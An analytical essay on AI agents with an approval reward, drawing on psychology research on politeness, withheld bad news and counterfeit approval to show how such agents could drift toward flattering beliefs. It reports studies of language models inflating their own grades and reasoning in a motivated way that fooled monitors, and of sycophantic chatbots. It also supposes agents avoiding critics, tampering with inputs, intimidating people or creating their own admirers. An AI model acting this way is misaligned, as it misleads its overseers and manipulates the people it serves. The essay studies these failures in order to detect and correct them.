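The protection from prediction errors also depends on how designers train the world model, which varies among existing systems. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, whose world model learns to compress sensory input and predict what will happen next, including rewards. Because the model is trained to predict rewards accurately, not to increase them, its training doesn't directly favor optimistic predictions.

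In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) used DreamerV3 to compare 24 built-in drives, such as curiosity and a preference for rarely visited places. They blocked each drive's training signals from changing the world model directly, so a drive could affect the model only by influencing where the agent went and what it saw.

The drives still made a large difference. In a game about gathering materials and making tools, the researchers tested how well agents could pursue the game's goals using only the world model they had built while exploring. With the best drive, agents reached 51% of the score of agents trained on those goals, while many other drives gave no advantage over random exploration. None of these drives was social, and the researchers measured how useful the models were, not whether they flattered the agent. But the experiment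 shows that even when the direct route is blocked, a reward can strongly affect an agent's beliefs through the evidence the agent chooses to gather. Curiosity did best overall, which suggests that a designer might pair an approval reward with a strong drive to learn.

Other systems train the world model to predict *value*, or expected future reward. The game-playing program MuZero works this way, so it doesn't have to model details that don't affect its success. But Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, proved that this training can favour a wrong model over the correct one when the model makes random predictions. Suppose Mara is equally likely to love a report, worth 10, or hate it, worth 0. A correct model predicts 10 half the time and 0 half the time, but its prediction matches her actual reaction only half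 the time, so its average squared error is 50. A wrong model that always predicts a lukewarm reaction, worth 5, has an average squared error of only 25.

This error makes the AI too certain, not too optimistic. Voelcker and colleagues correct it by drawing several predictions from the model and subtracting their variance. The error does not arise in models that always give a single prediction. An approval reward would add a problem that their paper did not study, because the reward would come from the AI's own beliefs. A model in which Mara always approves would produce a constant reward and predict it perfectly, as would a model in which she never approves. Training on value alone would not favour the flattering model, but it would no longer correct it either, so the AI's pursuit of approval could decide between the two.

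A designer can also train the world model and the agent's behaviour together to increase reward. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, showed that under their version of this method, the best model of an uncertain world is optimistic. It multiplies the true probability of each course of events by the reward it leads to, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose praise and criticism from Mara are equally likely, and lead to total rewards of 3 and 1. The model will give praise a probability of:

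(0.5 × 3) ÷ (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 75%

This formula expresses the drift described in the original argument. Eysenbach and colleagues consider the optimism useful because it may encourage the agent to explore. They also penalise predictions that look unrealistic, which keeps the agent from overestimating its total reward. But with an approval reward, the prediction about Mara itself triggers the reward, so a designer should not train the world model this way.

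### Motivated reasoning in trained language models

No one has yet built a machine with Byrnes's approval reward, but experiments with language models have tested parts of the argument. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), two small models did simple arithmetic, judged whether film reviews were positive, and summarised news articles, then graded their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward depended on the actual quality of the answers.

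When the grade was the reward, the models inflated it. On summaries, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. A version that received outside grades had an accuracy of about 0.20. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries but only 0.20 on film reviews, perhaps because it is less clear what makes a good summary. Even when the grades did not affect the reward, they exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 on summaries, so much of the error was ordinary overconfidence. The other model kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model that does useful work can still grade itself too highly.

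These models could write down a high number, and there is no evidence that it matched their actual estimate. An AI whose reward depends on a separately trained world model could not inflate its reward as easily. But inflation would be hardest to notice in subjects like approval, because opinions, like summaries, are harder to check than arithmetic.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied the reasoning that leads to an answer. They trained a small language model with rewards in five settings. In one, it learned to recommend quick payoffs over larger delayed ones. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite of the rewarded behaviour. With more training, it followed the principles less and increasingly used *motivated reasoning*, looking for reasons to support a conclusion it already favoured. It misread some principles and played down others.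 One model concluded that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry enough to fight racism.

This supports the premise that reward can shape thoughts, since the researchers rewarded only the model's answers, not the reasoning it gave to justify them. A larger model rated how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. One of the researchers scored 50 examples by hand, and 46 of those scores were within one point of the larger model's.

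A model engaged in motivated reasoning "thinks what it wants to think", as Howe and Carroll put it. This differs from hiding its real reasons, because its written reasoning may be a completely honest record of a biased process. A designer who reads it can still be misled. In Howe and Carroll's experiments, a small monitoring model sometimes caught a violation when it saw only the answer, but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. This happened more often as training continued. A larger monitor made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

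The evidence is limited because Howe and Carroll used one model, small by current standards, and ran each experiment once. The bias they found also came from a conflict between training and instructions, not from a wish to be liked. Byrnes expects that any AI able to direct its own thinking will have some tendency towards motivated reasoning, and that removing it completely would cripple the AI. He also expects a very capable AI to see that accurate beliefs are useful and to learn habits that correct for the tendency. Such correction seems likely for beliefs that help the AI get what it wants, but less likely for a belief that is rewarding in itself.

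### Signs of each kind of distortion

A designer could look for each kind of distortion by comparing the AI's beliefs and choices with evidence that it did not select.

| What is happening | What a designer would notice |
|---|---|
| The AI attends mostly to praise | It predicts the feedback it chose to read much better than a random sample |
| It asks people who will be kind | It sends more requests to generous raters, or words its questions more vaguely when it expects criticism |
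| It dwells on praise | It retrieves well-liked reports from memory more often than their number would explain |
| It stops thinking early | It checks good news less than equally surprising bad news |
| It avoids critics | It works with them less often, while ratings from randomly chosen people do not improve |
| It stops caring about a critic | Its estimate of her opinion stays accurate, but her disapproval produces less and less negative reward |
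| Reward is changing the world model directly | Its predictions are too favourable even when somebody else chose all its evidence |
| It tampers with its inputs | Its record of what people said differs from a separate copy |

A random sample can reveal selective attention fairly quickly. The AI that noticed only half of the bad opinions would expect about 67 good ones in a random sample of 100, but find about 50. That difference is more than three times what chance would usually produce. Other signs are more ambiguous. The AI may ask Tomas more often than Priya because he answers faster, so the designer would need to check whether the preference disappears when both take equally long.

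A designer should be careful about using these signs as penalties in training. Howe and Carroll warn that rewarding or punishing a model for how trustworthy its reasoning looks can teach it to hide the problem. An AI penalised for avoiding Priya might keep sending her reports but ignore her answers.

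## Correcting for politeness, white lies and withheld bad news

People who do not say what they think will mislead even an agent that gathers feedback fairly and interprets it without bias. When Mara privately rated a report 4 and called it a 7, most of the AI's error came from her politeness. Psychologists have measured how far people's words depart from their opinions, which gives designers some idea of how much to correct.

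### Withheld bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether people pass on bad news as readily as good news. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the experiment. While each of 36 participants worked on a task, an experimenter came in and announced that another participant, who was not there, should call home for good news or bad news. The experimenters then left, and an actor playing the other participant arrived.

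All but one of the 36 participants told the actor that there was a message. When the news was good, 82% said so, but only 26% did when it was bad, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call. Psychologists call this reluctance the *MUM effect*, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages".

In a 1972 follow-up, participants learned the news in a waiting room and then met either the person it concerned or a bystander. They told the bystander whether the news was good or bad in 85% of cases. They always told the person concerned when the news was good, but only half did when it was bad.

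People also keep quiet about problems that would take seconds to fix. In *“Just Letting You Know...” Underestimating Others’ Desire for Constructive Feedback* (2022), Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues sent researchers onto a university campus with lipstick, chocolate or red marker on their faces. Each researcher chatted briefly with students before handing them a survey. Of the 155 people who said they had noticed the mark, 4 told the researcher about it. Another 57 said they had not noticed it, though the team doubts this because the marks were obvious.

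### What people tell an artist

*Truth and Investment* (DePaulo and Bell, 1996) studied what people say when asked directly for their opinion. Ninety-four students looked at 19 paintings, chose the two they liked most and the two they liked least, and rated them from 1 to 9. They then learned that they would discuss these four with an art student. During the conversation, she said that one of the liked paintings and one of the disliked ones were special to her, because she had painted them or because they were among her favourites. The experimenters had told some students to be honest and others to be polite, and had given the rest no instructions. The table shows what the students said about the disliked painting that was special to her.

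| Instructions | Said they disliked it | Said they liked it |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 62% | 3% |
| None | 40% | 16% |
| Be polite | 22% | 16% |

Outright lies were fairly rare. Many participants listed things they liked about the painting instead of giving an overall verdict. They also criticised other artists' work more freely. Among those trying to be polite, 47% openly said they disliked a bad painting when the artist had no stake in it, compared with 22% when she cared about it. An AI could use this contrast to notice withheld criticism. If Mara criticises other people's reports but mentions only the nice charts in the AI's, her silence about the rest suggests she dislikes it.

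On average, participants had privately rated the disliked special paintings 2.3 and said afterwards they had tried to convey a 4.0. DePaulo and Bell then showed videos of the conversations to 21 judges, who knew which paintings the artist cared about. The judges thought the speakers were trying to convey 4.7 and really felt 3.8, so they allowed for politeness, but not enough. Some of this error may be caution, since the judges also guessed 6.0 for liked paintings that participants had rated 7.4.

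A smaller test shows the correction more clearly. Sixty-five people read transcripts of conversations about paintings, including some by the artist herself. Readers who knew a painting was hers estimated the speaker's liking at 4.7, while those who didn't know estimated it at 5.4. People evidently discount praise when they can see another reason for it.

### Why people hold back

People may want to spare the other person's feelings, or to avoid blame and awkwardness themselves. When Abi-Esber and colleagues asked students why they had not mentioned the mark, 40% of the answers concerned the researcher, such as not wanting to embarrass her, and 37% concerned the students themselves, such as not wanting to seem rude. These answers may overstate the students' concern for the researcher, because people don't always know their own motives and sparing her embarrassment is the more flattering reason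 to give.

Experiments that change the situation can separate the two motives better. In 1987 Charles Bond and Evan Anderson found that people hesitated to deliver a bad test result when the recipient could see them, but not when the recipient couldn't. This suggests that they were partly managing the impression they made.

However, people can be reluctant to pass on bad news even when there is nobody to impress. In the experiments for *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, finders sent on more postcards with good news than with bad news in every city except Madrid. Finders had little to fear from a recipient they didn't know, so a wish to spare the recipient fits this result better than fear does, although some finders may simply have disliked handling bad news.

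Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had happened to see an exam result a close friend wanted to know. Students who feared distressing the friend were much more reluctant to report a failure, and fear of blame added only a little to this reluctance. Whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email made no difference. The reactions were imagined, and Dibble points out that people may worry less about impressing a close friend. Both motives seem real, and their relative strength probably depends on the relationship.

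Another explanation is that people underestimate how much others want criticism. Abi-Esber and colleagues had 100 pairs of friends, roommates and romantic partners exchange real feedback over video. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Give More Feedback*, the receivers rated their wish to hear it at 7.0 out of 10, but the givers had guessed 5.2. While 86% of the receivers wanted the feedback, only 48% of the givers wanted to give it. The receivers still valued the feedback after hearing it, so they had not just been trying to sound open-minded. In another experiment, givers guessed more accurately after imagining themselves in the receiver's place, but still guessed too low.

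In 2025, Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, after concluding that she had committed research misconduct in other studies, which she denies. According to the paper, Gino helped with the ideas and the writing, while her co-authors ran the studies and analysed the data.

### A model of polite speech

To correct for politeness, an agent needs to know how opinions turn into words. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, model this as a choice. Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann gives each possible remark *w* a value:

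*U*(*w*) = *a* × ln *P*(*s* | *w*) + *b* × *E*[*V* | *w*] + *c* × ln *P*(*φ* | *w*) – cost(*w*)

The first term, informativeness, is higher when the remark would make Bob more likely to guess *s*, Ann's real opinion. The second, kindness, measures how good Bob would expect his poem to be after hearing the remark. The third is about looking good, and *φ* is the mixture of honesty and kindness that Ann wants Bob to see in her. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* are how much she cares about each term, and longer remarks have a slightly lower value. Ann usually picks a remark with a high value, but not always the highest.

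Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people what Ann would say in various situations, choosing from eight remarks such as "It was terrible" and "It wasn't bad". When Ann wanted to be both kind and informative about an awful poem, people tended to choose vague negatives like "It wasn't terrible". Only the model that included a third goal, looking good, reproduced this preference, since Ann has less reason to be vague without it. The best-fitting weights when Ann wanted to be both kind and informative were 0.36 for informing, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for looking good, which suggests that some apparent kindness is self-presentation. But the participants were imagining Ann, so the weights may show how people think politeness works more than how it actually works.

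A listener can run the model backwards. Bob hears the remark and asks which combinations of opinion and motive would have made Ann likely to say it:

*P*(opinion, motive | remark) ∝ *P*(remark | opinion, motive) × *P*(opinion) × *P*(motive)

If Ann calls the poem "amazing," Bob can't be sure whether she loved it or wanted to be nice. "Terrible" is easier to interpret, because she wouldn't say it to be kind.

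People do reason roughly like this. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Talking with tact*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2016) told 35 people what a speaker had said about something like a cake and whether the speaker wanted to be honest, nice or mean. When the speaker wanted to be nice, participants inferred a lower opinion from the same praise, and they discounted "amazing" more than "okay". They took "bad" at face value. For honest and nice speakers, the model explained 97% of the variation in participants' average answers. In ordinary life, though, listeners usually aren't told the speaker's goal.

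The right correction also varies with the speaker's background. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025) uses a similar model to compare how British and American English speakers interpret the same words. People also use some polite phrases out of habit, as *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* emphasises. If Mara says "great" whenever an email arrives, she has no motive for the agent to infer.

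### What "great" is worth

Suppose that half of a report's readers like it. Of those who like it, 95% say "great", and so do 70% of those who don't. After hearing "great" from one reader, the AI should conclude:

chance that the reader likes it = (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 58%

In this group, praise raises the probability that a reader is pleased only from 50% to 58%. Missing praise is far more informative, because it lowers the probability to 14%. An AI that assumes just 10% of displeased readers would say "great" will instead conclude from praise that the probability is 90%.

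| Displeased readers who say "great" | Correct belief after "great" | Correct belief without it | Average belief of an AI that assumes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 14% | 76% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% | 86% |

More feedback of the same kind will not expose the mistake. With the original figures, 825 of every 1,000 readers say "great". The overconfident AI can explain this by supposing that about 85% of readers like its reports and that nearly all the others are frank. This explanation predicts the same amount of praise as the correct one, so the AI cannot use prediction errors to tell them apart, and the flattering one gives it a higher approval reward.

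The artist experiment suggests that clear statements of liking are stronger evidence than this invented "great". Without instructions, 79% of participants said that they liked a special painting when they did, and 16% said so when they didn't. Starting from even odds, hearing "I like it" should raise the probability that the speaker likes the painting to 83%. Among participants told to be honest, the figures were 91% and 3%, which would raise that probability to 97%. Each group had only about 31 people, so the fall from 16% to 3% is a difference of about four people.

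An AI can also learn how polite a particular person is. Suppose it thinks Mara is equally likely to say "great" about 10% or 70% of the reports she dislikes. Her first "great" would raise its belief that she likes the report from 50% to 70%. If she had already criticised a different report, she would probably be the franker kind, and the same "great" would raise that belief to 78%. An AI that avoids its critics therefore loses the people whose praise is the strongest evidence of approval.

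### Feedback to the powerful

Differences in rank make these problems worse. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) summarises Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness, in which how carefully people phrase a request or criticism depends on the other person's power over them, their social distance and how much they are asking. Employees often don't raise concerns with a boss at all. In a study of 40 employees published by Frances Milliken and colleagues in 2003, 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to do so.

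Byrnes gives two reasons why powerful people end up surrounded by flunkies. First, they can choose their company, and they enjoy being with people who approve of them. Second, their subordinates also have an approval reward, which responds most strongly to important people. Byrnes considers himself frank and independent-minded, but he has talked to a few famous people he admires and felt an unusually strong pull to please them.

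Choosing agreeable company can have a large effect on the praise an AI hears, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose an AI has 100 colleagues, each equally likely to like or dislike any report. Half of them say "great" about 10% of the reports they dislike, and the other half about 70%. If the AI stops working with anyone who fails to praise a report, after five reports it will have about 21 colleagues left, 19 of them from the more polite half. A larger share of its colleagues will then praise each report, although they like its work no more than before. Powerful people also tend to overestimate their alliances, which would add to the error.

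An AI could gain this kind of power by writing staff appraisals, deciding whose requests to handle first, or being the only one that understands the accounts. Suppose people fear it so much that 95% of the displeased say "great", and it can learn nothing from praise. If the AI knows how often displeased people say "great", it gains nothing by frightening them, because its average estimate of the chance that someone is pleased stays at 50%. But if it always assumes that 10% of the displeased say "great", that average rises from 50% to 86% as people become more afraid. A designer who gives an approval-seeking AI a fixed correction for politeness therefore gives it a reason to make people fear it.

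The correction should grow with the AI's power over the person speaking. The drawback is that the AI can then learn very little from praise by people who depend on it, so it has to learn what they want in some other way.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to ask people for honesty and explain why it matters. When DePaulo and Bell did this, the share of participants who admitted disliking the artist's special painting rose from 40% to 62%, but more than a third still didn't admit it. The request would probably be less effective coming from an AI that people fear, since they might not believe it.

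Anonymity protects people from blame, so it should help most when the AI is powerful. It helps less when people want to spare the AI's feelings, if they think it has any, and the lost postcards suggest that people can be reluctant to give bad news even to strangers. The AI also can't ask the writer of an anonymous comment what they meant, or learn how polite that person usually is. In a team of three, the AI may still guess who wrote the comment.

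A go-between can preserve more of this information. People in the 1972 experiment were much more willing to share bad news with a bystander, so Mara might tell a human colleague what she would not tell the AI. The colleague may soften the message too, but a clear duty to pass it on could help. In a study by Head and colleagues, 35 students played managers who had to deliver budget decisions, and they most often chose to deliver refusals in person. The students could not keep quiet, however, so this shows only that people don't always seek distance when delivering bad news.

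Forced ranking works well when someone is equally polite about everything. If Mara adds three points to every report, her scores of 7, 8 and 6 still put the reports in the right order. Participants in the artist experiment also made their relative preferences clear, trying to convey 6.8 for the special paintings they liked and 4.0 for those they disliked, although politeness made this gap smaller than the real one.

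But a ranking doesn't show whether any of the reports are good, since the best of three bad reports still comes first. Politeness can also skew the ranking if Mara compares the AI's report with someone else's. Participants disliked the special and ordinary paintings equally but tried to convey 4.0 for the special ones and 3.2 for the others. The AI should therefore ask her to compare only its own reports, or hide who wrote each one.

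Asking for advice makes criticism feel more like help. In 2019 Jaewon Yoon, Ashley Whillans and colleagues reported that people asked for advice on a job application letter suggested 34% more areas for improvement than people asked for feedback. Asking for advice therefore gives the AI more criticism to use, but the number of suggestions is a poor measure of approval, because someone who loves a report may still suggest ten changes. If the reward fell with each suggestion, the AI would learn to stop asking for advice.

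Watching what people do avoids many of these problems. Suppose readers use 80% of the reports they like and 30% of those they dislike, regardless of what they say about them. If a reader praises a report and then uses it, there is a 78% chance they like it, compared with 28% if they praise it but don't use it. Choices can also reveal how polite people are. The AI that believed 90% of praise was sincere would expect readers to use about 75 of every 100 reports they praise, but would see them use only 59. This shortfall would be evidence that less of the praise was sincere than the AI believed, which the praise alone would not provide.

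Mara's choices also depend on things other than her opinion of a report. She may use a poor one because the deadline has passed, or ignore a good one because her project has ended. Monitoring what she does with every document would also invade her privacy, and might lead her to open reports just to be polite. The AI can learn least from her choices when she has no alternative to it, because she will then use its reports whether she likes them or not.

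## Detecting bought, staged and automated approval

Mara politely exaggerates her opinion of a report, but she does have an opinion. *Counterfeit approval* is a bought, staged or generated signal that looks like approval when nobody approves. For example, theatres bought applause, social media users buy likes, and chatbots generate praise for free.

### Hired applause

In 1820 a Parisian named Sauton opened an agency that supplied theatres with paid applause. Thompson (1920), in *Nothing New About Paid-For Applause*, describes how the trade worked. A theatre ordered as many clappers as it wanted, and a leader directed the group, which was called a *claque*. Some members had special jobs. A *rieur* laughed infectiously at the jokes, a *pleureur* (usually a woman) wept through the sad scenes, and a *bisseur* shouted for encores. *Commissaires* learned the work by heart and pointed out its merits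 to their neighbours.

Auguste Levasseur led the claque at the Paris Opéra for much of the early nineteenth century. According to the music critic George Hall, he studied the score, attended rehearsals and spread his clappers around the hall so that they would sound like an audience that couldn't contain itself. He also wore bright colours so that they could see him and follow his lead.

Prices are harder to establish. Flame Tree Pro's *The Claque* lists 5 francs for ordinary applause, 12.5 for groans and 15 for renewed applause, but gives no source. The claque's leader in turn paid the theatre for his position. According to *A Brief History of the Claque* (1964), one leader paid 6,000 francs at the Opéra, which he could recover from the performers. In a satirical article from Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words*, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, an actor pays 500 francs for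 extra support, and the other actors hear about it and pay too. Everyone who pays gets a storm of applause and anyone who refuses gets silence, so neither is good evidence of how well someone acted.

Performers often knew that the applause was bought, and some still cared how much they got. Thompson quotes a claque leader's reply to the actress Rachel, who had complained that her second performance got less applause than her first. At the first, he had led the applause 33 times, and his men's efforts had included three acclamations, four hilarities and two "indefinite explosions". They were so exhausted that he had to cut the applause planned for the second. But Rachel may have wanted the applause for its influence on the rest of the audience rather than for its own sake.

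Hired applause is hard to recognise from the stage because it can prompt the rest of the audience to clap. Joseph Wechsberg, a music student in 1920s Vienna, auditioned for the claque by starting the applause after an aria. Hall quotes his account, in which he clapped alone, a few others joined in, and soon the whole house was clapping. A singer who believed that the public was applauding would have been right, but might not have known that a claque recruit had started it.

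The best clue that applause is hired is that it doesn't depend on the performance. In Palermo in 1982, Hall saw 15 or 20 youths enter the gallery during an aria, cheer when it ended, leave, and come back just before the end of the next important number. Bad timing is another clue, but it exposes only amateurs. A manufacturer offered the Viennese claque leader, Schostal, 1,000 schillings to support his wife's debut, but Schostal refused because she wasn't good enough. The husband instead filled hundreds of seats with acquaintances, who clapped at the wrong moments, and the audience hissed. Schostal's refusal also means that his claque's applause was some evidence of quality, though it reflected only one man's judgement, however many people clapped.

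Recorded laughter in comedy shows copies the same kind of cue. It is aimed at the listener, not the comedian, but it shows whether a recorded reaction can change someone's opinion of a work. In 2019 Qing Cai and colleagues added laughter to 40 deliberately weak jokes (Cosmos, *Laugh tracks do make us laugh*). Participants found the jokes funnier with laughter, and spontaneous laughter helped more than posed laughter. According to Inverse, this held equally for the 48 neurotypical and 24 autistic adults who took part.

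Listeners also care who is laughing. In *It's not funny if they're laughing* (Platow and colleagues, 2005), people listening to a comedy recording laughed longer and rated the material more highly when they believed the laughing audience belonged to their own group rather than another. Laughter can therefore affect listeners through what they infer about the people laughing, as well as through its sound. Neither experiment shows what happens when listeners know that nobody laughed at the material.

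### Likes

A like on social media imitates a small act of approval, and the total works like a show of hands. Sherman, Payton and Hernandez (2016), in *The Power of the Like in Adolescence*, scanned the brains of 34 teenagers while they looked at 148 photos, including 40 of their own from Instagram. Each photo appeared with a number of likes that supposedly came from about 50 other teenagers, but the researchers had invented the numbers. They sorted each participant's own photos by content and randomly gave half of each group many likes and the other half few, so the photos with many likes were not simply better.

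When the teenagers saw their own photos with many likes, several brain regions linked to reward, including the nucleus accumbens, were more active. They also tended to agree with the supposed majority about which photos to like, especially when the photos were their own. Brain activity alone can't show that they enjoyed the likes, since these regions do more than produce pleasure.

Behaviour on real platforms is better evidence that likes are rewarding. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people. Their model comes from research on animals that press a lever for food. Posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means missing likes, and the more likes a person usually gets, the more each hour of waiting costs. In the simplest version of this theory, with *t* the time between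 posts, *C* the effort and *R* the usual rate of likes:

total cost = *C* ÷ *t* + *R* × *t*

This cost is lowest when *t* is the square root of *C* ÷ *R*, so a 1% rise in likes should shorten the wait by about 0.5%. On Instagram, the wait fell by about 0.34% for each 1% rise in the model's estimated reward rate. For about 70% of Instagram users, the model with learning explained posting times better than one without it.

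Popular people might post more for some other reason, so Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment. For 25 minutes, 176 participants could post amusing pictures whenever they wanted. Each picture received a random number of likes, between 0 and 9 in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. Participants waited about 11% longer between posts when they got fewer likes, even though the likes were fake and had nothing to do with the pictures. The effect was weaker in people with more Instagram followers, who may have got used to likes.

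These experiments show that fake likes affect people who think they are real. It is unclear whether they also affect people who know they are fake. Someone who buys likes for their own posts knows this, but may only want to impress others.

Fake approval is cheap to buy. In 2019, researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence bought 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers for €300. About four fifths of these were still online four weeks later. In December 2025, a team at the University of Cambridge published an index of what sellers charge to get a fake account past a platform's text-message check. The average was about 26 cents for an American phone number and almost $5 for a Japanese one.

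A post's total number of likes leaves out the details that could show whether the likes are fake. Someone who can see the individual accounts may find that they all liked the post within a minute, or that they like hundreds of unrelated things every day.

Legal penalties can discourage faking. A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake reviews, including those written by AI, and the sale or purchase of fake indicators of influence, such as followers and likes from bots. The ban on buying indicators applies only if buyers knew or should have known that the indicators were fake and used them to exaggerate their importance for a commercial purpose, so it might not cover an agent that buys likes just to feel liked.

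### Automated flattery

A chatbot's praise resembles a considered opinion because it usually refers to what the person said or did. But even crude praise from a computer can affect people who know it's empty. In 1997 B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people work on a task with a computer. One group believed its praise reflected their performance, a second knew it didn't, and a third got neutral feedback. People who knew the praise was empty still felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than the neutral group did. They responded much like the people who thought the praise was sincere, but with about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the two praised groups.

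In a 2010 study, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta examined flattery with an obvious motive, such as a shop complimenting its customers' taste. People discounted the compliment when they thought about the motive, but their first favourable reaction remained alongside the corrected opinion and later had more influence than that opinion did.

As with cross-talk, an agent could have an accurate belief and still get an undeserved approval reward. Its world model may correctly represent the shop as indifferent to anyone's taste, while a short-term predictor trained on sincere compliments still responds to the familiar words and triggers some reward. This is a guess, because Chan and Sengupta measured opinions of the flatterer, not reward.

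Modern chatbots can tailor their flattery to a person's own life. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of a set of online posts where readers had voted that the writer was wrong.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

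| Experiment | How far "in the right" people felt after flattery, compared with an unflattering reply | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Telling people that the reply came from an AI made no significant difference. But this is a weaker test than Fogg and Nass's, because people didn't know that the AI would have taken their side whatever they had done. The imagined disputes also compared supportive replies with critical ones, so part of the difference may come from criticism lowering people's opinion of their own conduct.

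In an earlier version of the research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, so their own judgement didn't protect them. The flattering replies also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. An agent that listened to such a chatbot might therefore think less about the people whose approval it is supposed to want.

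Describing a conflict from both sides can expose this kind of flattery. If Nadia quarrels with a friend, she can describe the quarrel to a chatbot once as herself and once as the friend. If the chatbot says both times that the person asking did nothing wrong, its answer depends on who is asking. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), another study led by Myra Cheng, language models took the side of whoever was asking in 48% of such pairs.

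### Why counting fails

Suppose a department either likes the AI's work or doesn't, and the AI considers both equally likely. Like the polite readers earlier, each reader says "great" 95% of the time if the department likes the work and 70% if it doesn't, so each "great" is 1.36 times likelier from a department that approves. If *n* readers say it independently:

odds after = odds before × 1.36ⁿ

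If ten independent readers say "great", the odds that the department approves are about 21 to 1, so the AI should be about 95% sure. If one reader says "great" and nine accounts copy it, the AI has only one independent opinion and should be 58% sure. If the ten messages come from two independent readers, it should be 65% sure, and if they come from five, 82%. An AI that just counts messages will be 95% sure in all of these cases.

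Even a small suspicion of staging changes the result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has arranged for every reader to say "great" regardless of what they think.

| Readers, all of whom say "great" | Belief if the praise is certainly genuine | Belief with a 10% chance of staging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 57% |
| 10 | 95% | 84% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 75% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 51% |

More praise eventually makes the AI less confident that the department likes the work. Even in a department that does like it, one reader in twenty doesn't say "great", so a hundred "great"s in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. After that many, the AI should be about 97% sure that the praise is staged and so isn't evidence of what the department thinks.

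A few complaints would make the praise more convincing, but people can fake complaints too. The *Household Words* article (Dickens Journals Online) describes a hired man who hissed from a dark corner just after a singer's best moment. The audience was so indignant that it burst into real applause.

### Comparing the defences

Verifying who gave the praise works well against bots. If the AI accepts praise only from colleagues who have logged in with a company account, a hundred fake accounts add nothing. Verification would not have stopped the claque, whose members were real people with tickets. It also makes honest anonymous criticism harder, so the AI could require a login for praise but not for complaints.

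Discounting correlated signals would work better against a claque, because the same people start clapping at the same moment every night. The AI could treat such a group as a single source. But people also agree for good reasons, and a newsletter can send fifty real readers to a report in the same minute. If the AI treated ten independent readers as one, it would be 58% sure when it should be 95% sure. It would then get too little reward, but this mistake wouldn't give anyone a reason to produce more duplicate approvals.

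Approval is harder to fake when the person giving it has to spend their own time or money. Applause at the Opéra could be expensive, but the performers and the theatre paid for it, so the price reflected only how much they wanted it. If Mara spends an hour building on a report, she gives up her own time. Someone could still pay her for it, but paying a hundred colleagues to do the same would cost far more than buying a hundred likes. The drawback is that busy people's approval would count for less, even if they liked the report just as much.

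A designer could also give no reward for a bare count. The number of likes could still inform the AI's beliefs, but it would produce reward only if the AI concluded that particular people approved. This removes the simplest reason to collect likes, but it also ignores large audiences whose members the AI will never know. The rule may be hard to maintain in a circuit like Byrnes's. If high counts often come just before real praise, a short-term predictor will learn to respond to the count itself, as it learns to respond to the word "spider". To prevent this, the designer would have to keep counts out of the predictor's context or regularly show the AI high counts that aren't followed by approval.

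These defences work best together because verification and discounting correct what the AI believes, while the rule about counts limits what can trigger the reward. They matter even if the AI never tries to cheat, because anyone who can fake approval can train it. A colleague who wants his requests handled first could send fifty fake thank-you messages each time the AI puts him at the top of the list.

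### An agent that makes its own admirers

An AI could also fake approval itself, for example by writing a program that says "great" every morning. As with the delusion box, this should not raise a reward based on the AI's beliefs if its world model is accurate.

The harder case is an AI that creates admirers with real opinions. Suppose it could train other AIs to sincerely love its reports, assuming that such systems can approve of anything at all. It would be correct to believe that they approve, and anyone who checked would find that they exist and mean what they say. Their praise would be worthless as evidence of quality, because the AI made them to give it. The AI would still earn an approval reward, because that reward depends on being liked.

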